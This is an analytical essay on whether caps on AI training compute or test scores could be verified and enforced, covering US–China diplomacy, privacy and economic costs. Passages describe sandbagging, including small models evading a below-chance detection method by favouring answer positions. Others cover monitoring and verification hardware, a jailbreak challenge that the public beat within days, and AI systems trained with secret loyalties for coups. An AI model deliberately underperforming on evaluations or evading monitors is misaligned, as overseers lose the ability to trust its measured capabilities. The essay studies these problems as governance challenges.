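Engineers have begun to test parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, a later version of the H100, but has not announced results. It has also tested memory wiping, which would periodically erase a rack so that nobody could build up a half-trained model on it. The first test took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

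In the other project, the start-up Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for a government-funded institute to attack the system using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance. The results will be published even if they are bad. The system has yet to meet its targets, which are to estimate compute from power with an error of at most 10% and to detect when somebody moves the chips or sends too much traffic. But the independent attackers make this a better test than a company's trial of its own product.

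Much of the engineering has not started. The developers of *Fides*, an open-source software version of a network tap, cite Amodo's review of 17 pieces of work that Plan A's approach requires, which found four active, six not started and seven not on track. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers mostly agree on what a minimum working system should contain and are finishing papers on its design. They still have to work out how to install the taps securely, how to power them and where to put the verifier's own equipment.

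Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. If serious work began in 2027 and took the full five years, the verification system would be ready in 2032, three years after the agreement. Until then, the two governments could station inspectors in each other's data centres. Harack and colleagues think this would be comparatively quick to arrange, but each government would have to let the other's inspectors much closer to its secrets.

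## Whether a limit on compute holds capability down

Even if the inspectors succeed and nobody trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, models could still become much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress, and a compute limit restricts only the first.

Compute is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a stand-in for capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk, since compute only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts harm. This imprecision is tolerable in the EU's AI Act because, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains, the Act uses compute to pick out models that deserve further attention. A cap would decide legality by compute alone, so it would ban a harmless model above the limit and allow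 a dangerous one below it.

### The same compute buys more each year

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data that give the same performance with less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP matches a run of 10^24 × g^t FLOP with today's methods. To keep capability constant, the government would have to divide the cap by g^t.

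The table shows this calculation for three years. For the last column, we again assume that one H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^24 run would match in today's FLOP | Cap that would hold capability level | Time for one H100 to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.9 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4.4 months |
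| 20 times | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.6 days |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 3 hours |

At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10^21, below the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to be inspected under the draft, would reach that cap in about eight days. Under the caps in the last two rows, anyone with a single chip could break the law within a week, and network taps would be useless.

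The right row is hard to choose. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues found the threefold rate in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about six. They placed models on a single capability scale and compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same methods. Capability rose by k = 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, it also rose by 0.297 a year more than extra compute could explain. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

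exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak part is k, which comes from three families of four models each. When Ho and colleagues used the families separately, they got rates of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50.

By the same figures, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year even at fixed compute. A cap that froze compute but did not restrict research would therefore have slowed progress by a little under half.

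The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft agreement. For each score on an index of tests, he found the least training compute any model had yet needed to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. One of his examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it would have been lawful under a cap of 10^24. Scher found that it outperformed a Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier that had taken roughly ten times as much.

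Scher's figures measure how quickly others catch up to a capability that already exists. Catching up is easier than extending the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Under a worldwide cap, developers would eventually run out of larger models to learn from. An exempt project would keep making them, and the cap on everyone else would weaken if outsiders could query or steal its models.

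The post's guess is that training as a whole becomes 10 times more compute-efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A government could not use these numbers to schedule reductions in its cap, because over three years they imply dividing it by anything from 8 to 125,000. It would have to train or test models at the cap each year to see what they could do.

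### Whether a cap slows research too

Researchers test new methods by training models, so a limit on compute should also slow the gains in efficiency. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a formula that economists apply to research in general. If A is the efficiency of the best methods and E is the compute spent on experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

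The larger β is, the more quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as E grows at a steady rate, A does too. The model predicts that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast.

If E stopped growing, A would no longer grow exponentially. Assuming for simplicity that β is 1, if A had been growing threefold a year, it would grow 4.3-fold over the next three years instead of 27-fold. If it had been growing sixfold a year, it would grow 6.4-fold instead of 216-fold. The cap in the table could then stay near 10^23.

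However, E is the total compute used for experiments, while a cap like MIRI's limits the size of each run, so a company could do thousands of small runs at once. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only compute holds research back, so a large number of AI researchers could not speed it up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested that idea with two statistical models. In one, research labour could readily replace compute, but in the other, which allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the frontier, it could hardly do so at all.

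Some evidence suggests that small runs gain less from new methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as runs get larger, chiefly the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

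Epoch AI uses this work to calculate a gain of 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, or about elevenfold over three years. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out most of the recent improvement in data.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much compute it takes to discover better algorithms. Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could repeat in 28 hours. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, could still have made about half of the discoveries. A limit of eight H100s would have had a similar effect.

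Barnett counted only published successes, so the research as a whole used more compute than he estimated. But researchers short of compute would waste less of it. He found that the compute behind such discoveries grew about 2.5-fold a year, and projects that a typical discovery would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap at that level might begin to slow research then.

These results are compatible. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its benefit came later, in much larger runs. Under a cap, people could keep inventing, but each invention would probably bring less benefit. Efficiency would therefore improve more slowly than the sixfold rate, though it is very unlikely to stop improving. On this evidence, the MIRI draft's separate ban on research into better methods looks necessary, but it would be much harder to enforce than the cap because much of the research needs only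 a few chips.

### Gains after training

A finished model can also become more capable without further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

One way to gain capability under a training cap is to use more computing when the model answers, which the cap does not restrict. Goemans and colleagues report that a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers combined many of its attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more word fragments.

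Tools can also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once someone describes a good arrangement of tools and instructions, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues contrast this with the model itself, which a company can keep secret.

The third source is restricted data or equipment, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. At that rate, a lawful model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform in one field like a model trained with 10^27. The public would not have the data, so an intelligence service could keep a large advantage over the public while obeying the cap.

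Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and extra computing helped earlier models very little. This is a good argument for a low cap, which would also limit the gains from tools, but it is weaker now that the public has models strong enough to benefit from them. Goemans and colleagues answer that cheaper additions let more people reach a dangerous level, even if the best models stay ahead. They suggest that cloud companies might watch for unusual computing patterns, but doubt whether this would be legal or commercially practical.

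### Limiting measured capability instead

A law could avoid the proxy and set a maximum score, as OpenAI's proposed thresholds would do in part. Ho and colleagues have shown how to turn many tests into one number. In their method, a model with capability C takes a test of difficulty D and slope α, and its expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. If α is 2, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 88%, two units 98% and three units 99.8%. The test easily separates the first two models but barely separates the last two. Researchers call a test saturated when models score too high for it to separate them well.

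A regulator would need a constant supply of harder tests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that GLUE, an early language test, remained useful for about two years and the general-knowledge test MMLU for about four. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, seems likely to last about two, with leading models scoring 96% to 97% by July 2026. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used tests and says that writing and checking new problems takes too long to keep up. It also reports that transcripts of correct answers still help to distinguish models after the scores no longer do, which might extend a test's life.

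The choice of tests would be politically contested. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one test into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, so a company could change its legal position by changing the list of tests. Small errors would also matter, because the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular fields. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected at programming and worse at locating photographs, while Gemini models did the reverse. A model could stay under an overall limit and still be dangerous in virology, so a regulator would need separate limits for the fields it feared most. It would also have to specify the tools and computing allowed during the test. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly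 ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, which is a better question for a law to ask than what the model can do at its best.

Finally, a model may do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer whose model is slightly over the limit would also have a motive to make it score low. Psychologists have a method for detecting people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing would get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so someone who gets only 5 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them.

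*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this method to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25 percent, the same as one that doesn't know the answers, so the method doesn't detect it. An examiner might notice the pattern, and larger models may behave differently, but a capability cap would depend on solving this problem.

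### What each limit would do to a public advisor

| Use of the advisor | Fixed cap on training compute | Cap on an overall score | Cap in dangerous fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a lease | Improves more slowly; can still add a legal database | Stops improving at the limit | Unaffected |
| Diagnosing a rare illness | Improves more slowly; longer thinking helps | Stops improving at the limit | Mostly unaffected |
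| Finding flaws in a hospital's software | Improves for defenders and attackers alike | Stops improving for both | Weaker, unless defenders get an exemption |
| Answering questions about pathogens | May become dangerous as methods improve | May be dangerous below the limit | Restricted |

If a limit applies to an advisor's overall score, a developer whose advisor has reached it can improve the advisor's mathematics only by making it worse at something else. Patients could get worse diagnoses as a result. Limits in particular fields avoid this problem and suit a public advisor best, provided that the regulator can find tests whose results a model or its developer cannot fake.

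A compute cap is easier to check, but it can't guarantee equal access. Suppose a public developer and a company both train with exactly 10^24 FLOP, and the company's secret methods are a year ahead, which makes them six times as efficient at the sixfold yearly rate. To match the company's model, the public developer would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the law forbids. Without a cap, a rich rival could overcome the company's lead by buying more compute, but under a cap the company would keep its lead until somebody else discovered the same methods or it had to publish them, as Plan A would require.

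## Who would agree, who would enforce, and what power that gives them

These limits on compute or test scores would work only if governments adopted and enforced them. The United States and China matter most because, by the estimate in the middle-power memo described earlier, they together control about 90% of the world's AI compute.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The American government opposed any binding limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI", as reported in ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. (His administration uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI in general.)

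Trump's alternative is a voluntary accord. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. The White House document is one page long and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

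Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step in many ways. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to comply might face a case. But no signatory has promised to cap the capability of its models or to give anyone access to them.

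According to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days from early October, or until around the end of January, to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI. Trump has also told the task force to help preserve American leadership in AI. A common limit would tend to erode that leadership, because rivals could catch up with companies that had to stop.

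American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Before the November summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover preventing misunderstandings, testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), none of which limits what anyone may build.

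After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans to always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

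An unwritten understanding about weapons is weak evidence that a cap is coming, but arms control also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach a far more intrusive agreement by 2029.

Other governments want more. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a statement that 22 leaders had endorsed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the leaders want mandatory testing before companies deploy advanced models. They also ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined levels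 of capability. The statement is not binding and does not define those levels.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch. All four can veto Security Council decisions, a power that Baruch tried to remove from atomic control in 1946. The countries whose leaders signed hold less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, so they could pay for an institution but not impose a limit through it. The signatories also ask that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating AI. This request comes closest to a public baseline, but it would help governments and their experts more directly than individuals such as tenants or patients.

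Some of the pressure comes from inside the companies. More than 1,200 employees have signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter mentioned earlier. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask for the tools that would make a pause possible, but not for a pause itself.

The signatories also disagree about what those tools should be. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the labs design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry fear a race, but it doesn't show that they would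 accept any particular cap.

Larsen, Kokotajlo and their co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at only 5% to 20%.

### Why the leader is harder to persuade

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical post quoted earlier, doubts that China would want the agreement. China's AI models are perhaps eight months behind America's, but it leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. Its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in one technology would cost them their independence. A co-author of Plan A replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since whoever is falling behind generally has more to gain from one.

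Suppose a race between two countries ends either in a catastrophe for both, with probability r, or with one dominating the other. If there is no catastrophe, the leading country has an 80% chance of winning. If winning is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − r) to the leading country. It would gain from a treaty worth 0.5 to each country only if r is above 37.5%. The other country would gain from the same treaty even if r were zero.

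The leader would sign more readily if the treaty gave it a larger share. With 65%, it would need to believe only that r was above about 19%. This may be why MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, though that makes the project look less international to other countries. If the two countries were evenly matched, equal shares would attract each country if it saw any risk of catastrophe.

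Real governments also care about trade, pride and the next election, and they may disagree about who is ahead. Still, the calculation shows how much depends on each leader's private estimate of the danger. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Trump described AI in Shenzhen as "almost completely good". An obvious accident or a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could quickly change that view.

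### Punishing a country that cheats

Plan A would let the United States and China each destroy the other's AI compute, but whichever did so would lose its own in return. The critic calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. A government that found a secret project could then do more than complain, and the threat should discourage anyone from starting one.

A threat works only if the other side believes it. Let L be the cost to a government of losing its own compute, H the harm it would suffer if the other side's violation succeeded, and p the chance of that. It would rationally carry out the threat only if

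p × H > L.

If H is 100 and L is 5, the government would act on a violation with as little as a 5% chance of success. But under Plan A, businesses in both countries would come to depend on AI, so L would grow. If L reached 40, the government would tolerate any violation with less than a 40% chance of success. The threat to respond to a small breach would therefore become less credible as the agreement brought more economic benefit.

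The critic adds that both sides know radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous training run might show up only as an alarming report from experts who disagreed among themselves. A country less dependent on AI chips might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage over its rival, and an unstable president might do it for reasons unrelated to AI.

The co-author replied that even a fairly unstructured arrangement would improve on the present one, and invited the critic to propose a better one. That is a fair defence of the plan's general direction, but governments would probably need intermediate penalties before they signed. For example, a country caught hiding one data centre might have to shut down two declared ones for a year. A penalty of that size would be believable because enforcing it would not ruin the country that demanded it.

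Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to advanced chips. This penalty should work on most of them because so few companies can make the chips. The United States is already using it against China without a treaty. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

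Washington therefore has little left to threaten China with, but it could offer to relax the restrictions if China joins. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the offer is very valuable now but will lose value each year.

Inside each country, regulators could fine companies or withdraw their licences. A fine discourages cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the profit. If breaking the limit were worth $10 billion to a company and auditors caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to be more than $20 billion. Withdrawing a licence would hurt the company more, but its customers would also lose their service, so a government might hesitate to do that to a company with several hundred million users.

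### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States government has already made a company withdraw a leading model from everyone. In June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for about two weeks. TechCentral notes that the controls were designed for physical goods and that Lutnick was stretching them to cover an online service. Anthropic said there were no rules for the negotiations that ended the suspension.

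The episode shows that a government can halt a model quickly. Lutnick needed no treaty, new law, inspectors or devices in data centres, because Anthropic was an American company running the models itself. He could not have halted an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and the US government could not order a Chinese company to switch off a model in Shanghai.

The order also did not work as a cap, because it did not limit what Anthropic or its competitors could train. It took two models away from the public, which lowered the public baseline for two weeks. An export rule normally restricts people abroad to protect people at home, but under this order Americans lost the models too.

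The lack of an agreed test was probably the greatest weakness, because no one could settle whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. Hassabis's proposed standards body would supply one, but companies would at first take part voluntarily. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, sees that as a flaw, according to TechCentral. International financial standards worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them, and he thinks that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion". At present, Washington can act without rules, and its accord with the companies has no penalties.

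People who lost Fable 5 could switch to another company's model. If a single public advisor were also the best system the law allowed, an order like Lutnick's would leave its users with nothing comparable. A law that created such an advisor would need to specify who could suspend it, why and for how long, and let a court overturn a suspension.

### How an agreement would loosen or end

A government deciding whether to sign would want to know how it could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight sets of treaties covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what would count as success and end the treaty. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation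 Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not accept that it has left.

Finke rates possible conditions for raising the compute limit in an agreement like MIRI's by how well each tracks the real danger, how easily members could verify it, how much freedom it leaves governments, and how well it has worked before.

| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
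|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all members must agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

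These ratings are judgments, and some look generous. Finke acknowledges, for example, that somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause AI incidents deliberately, so counting incidents is less simple than it sounds. Companies that wanted the limit raised would work just as hard to meet a condition's wording without reducing the danger.

Progress in safety is the condition that matters most, but it is hard to define. In one test that Finke cites, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers to ten questions, and none of them succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the agreement had treated the first test as proof of safety, governments would have raised the limit because of a result that public testing overturned in less than a week.

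Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose better conditions. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could agree to extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

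What happens in a deadlock is probably the most important part of this design. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, a government that wants to start racing again only has to reject every proposal for five years. Under the MIRI draft, the limits instead stay in place unless both the United States and China accept a change. That protects people from a hasty return to racing, but also lets either country keep the limits long after they have stopped being useful.

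A fixed end date is also dangerous because companies could stockpile chips for the day the agreement lapsed. With chip stocks doubling every year, they would have 32 times as many after five years as when they signed, but would have tested their safety methods only on models below the limit. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke and Plan A both envisage, would avoid a sudden jump. A separate law should also guarantee public access, or people could lose it just as private developers became free to build models more capable than the public one.

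### What the enforcer could see

Verification gives governments knowledge as well as control. Under Plan A, people would use nearly all advanced AI in monitored data centres. The critic argues that governments could then read almost anything that passed through them. Businesses would ask AI for strategy, and candidates would ask it how to win elections. A government that could see those requests would know its opponents' plans before they acted on them.

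Plan A allows some services to keep no record of what people ask, up to a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The critic reports limits of 100 million for services that keep records only some of the time and 100 billion for everything else. If all three limits were reached, the services that keep no records would make up about one-millionth of the total.

If engineers can build the Cankaya design described earlier, it would let two governments check a treaty without either of them reading everyone's conversations. But each government could still demand those conversations from companies on its own territory.

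One commenter on the critical post argued that the US government could already do this with closed models and with open ones running on large cloud services. Another replied that the government currently has to go through a company and claim some reason to suspect wrongdoing. Direct access to the hardware would remove that step, along with the company's opportunity to refuse or sue.

The critic's strongest point is that the privacy rules could disappear without anyone breaking the treaty's main bargain. The United States and China would watch each other for forbidden training because each would lose if the other cheated, but neither government would lose anything if both stopped protecting private conversations. A commenter generalised this into an objection to almost every plan, arguing that any arrangement that limits AI without concentrating power has an otherwise identical version in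 which the people running it keep the power, and that they would always prefer that version.

The co-author conceded that the two governments could begin with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version. He argued that the same could happen under other plans, and that most would be worse because fewer companies and countries would have frontier models and the public would see less of how they worked. He thought a complete halt was the only alternative with a serious case for being less frightening on surveillance. He also said Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of use went unrecorded. Given his view, the agreement should not require so much recording.

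A privacy rule is most likely to survive if removing it would hurt someone powerful. One commenter expects European governments to insist on private AI for their own secrets, and expects companies that could not compete on capability to compete on privacy instead. The critic doubts that European governments would share their secure systems with foreigners. He would rather rely on start-ups running open-weight models. He compares these models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because a government can't treat every user as a suspect and anyone can switch to it when they need to. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would gradually remove this protection.

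### Who could seize power with it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, examines a more direct danger. People who want to seize a country have usually needed soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few people could seize power without them. The report describes three ways this might happen: leaders could openly make the systems loyal to themselves, someone could train the systems to have a secret loyalty, or a small group could have exclusive access to the capabilities that matter for a coup.

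This argument rests on history and expected capabilities, since nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way. A low limit like MIRI's would probably leave AI systems unable to replace an army's officers, which would preserve the officers' ability to refuse orders. That protection would be much weaker under Plan A, because models would eventually do experts' work more cheaply than people. Plan A's published research would make secret loyalties easier to find, and its many companies would make exclusive access less likely, but neither would stop a head of government from ordering the army to use systems that obeyed only him.

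A project exempt from the limit concentrates the risk of a coup in one place. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks and, if they do need one, to build protections against coups into it.

| Arrangement | Who has the best models | Who could read people's questions | Who could cut people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, as in late 2026 | The leading companies | The company, and governments that compel it | The company, or its government, as with Fable 5 |
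| MAGIC | The consortium | Whoever runs any public version | The consortium and its member states |
| Plan A | Supervised data centres, open to those who pay | Companies, and governments that misuse the monitoring | Regulators, or either superpower by destroying compute |
| MIRI draft | Whoever had them when it began | The company, and to some extent inspectors | The technical body, if it cannot verify a site |

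A cap spreads capability most when nobody is exempt, but it gives the people who enforce it a power over everyone that no single company has today. Those people should not also run the public advisor. The American government has instead been putting separate offices under one official. Vedomosti reports that Clayton, who leads the intelligence agencies and the AI task force, also took temporary charge of the White House cybersecurity office in November. Whatever his intentions, an official with all three jobs would be well placed to misuse a national advisor.

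### Safeguards for a public system

**Shared control.** If the founding countries each hold part of an encrypted model, as MacAskill proposes, the risk of misuse depends heavily on how many must cooperate to unlock it. Suppose nine founders each hold one part, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a government willing to misuse the system. If unlocking the model takes five parts, the chance that such governments hold enough is about 0.09%.

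Requiring all nine countries to cooperate would make seizure almost impossible, but would let any one of them stop the service. If each had a 20% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 87%. If only five had to cooperate, the chance of too few doing so would be about 2%. These figures hold only if the countries act independently, which is doubtful when one of them holds 52% of the votes and defends several of the others. Shared control would protect people best if the countries were not all close allies.

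Letting people use their guaranteed access on any approved system, with several suppliers to choose from, would protect against shared flaws, as suggested earlier. It would also let someone who suspects one advisor of giving slanted answers ask another.

If one regulator licensed every supplier, it could use its power to withdraw licences for exceeding the cap to threaten any of them for other reasons. It could demand users' conversations, for example, or discourage answers that embarrassed ministers. The law could reduce this risk by listing the only grounds for withdrawal, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, and keeping the service running while a court considers the case.

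**Private queries.** An advisor could process questions without storing them, except when software flagged something dangerous. A commenter on the critical post suggests warning the user when this happens and deleting the record if a check finds nothing wrong. This is much better than recording everyone, but it would still flag many innocent people. Suppose an advisor gets a billion questions a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the software catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 dangerous questions and about a million harmless ones. A tenant's question about whether her landlord could legally enter with a master key might be one of the million, so the rules on who could read a flagged question, and how soon they had to delete it, would matter as much as the software's accuracy.

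## What a cap would cost

Even if governments enforced a cap fairly and without monitoring people's conversations, it would have three drawbacks. Scientists would make some discoveries later, developers would have less reason to outdo one another, and licences and inspections would cost money and discourage newcomers.

### Discoveries that would come later

The clearest examples from 2026 are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. According to Understanding AI, independent mathematicians have checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November. OpenAI's October results are less certain because most of the main ones had no computer-checkable proof. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have ruled out the models behind all this work.

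A cap usually delays a discovery, so the cost depends on how long other people would have taken. If Buckmaster and Alpöge would have finished their own work on the Navier–Stokes equations within a year, OpenAI's secret model brought that proof forward by a year at most. (They were using AI themselves, so a low cap would have slowed them too.)

Biology has produced a similar dispute. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have saved the group some time, but it's hard to say how much.

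People die when a new treatment arrives a year late, so a delay in medical research does much more harm than a delay in proving a theorem. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that faster research and development was the most promising way for AI to raise growth. A cap on the best models would therefore most restrict the use of AI from which economists expect the largest gains.

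They disagree widely about the size of those gains. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collected forecasts that AI would add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti are near the bottom of that range. In one version of a paper on automation, they calculated that the speed-up from automating more work would leave output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060, because "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, hold up everything else. If they are right, a cap that prevented the whole speed-up would cost 4% of output in 2040, and one that allowed some progress would cost less.

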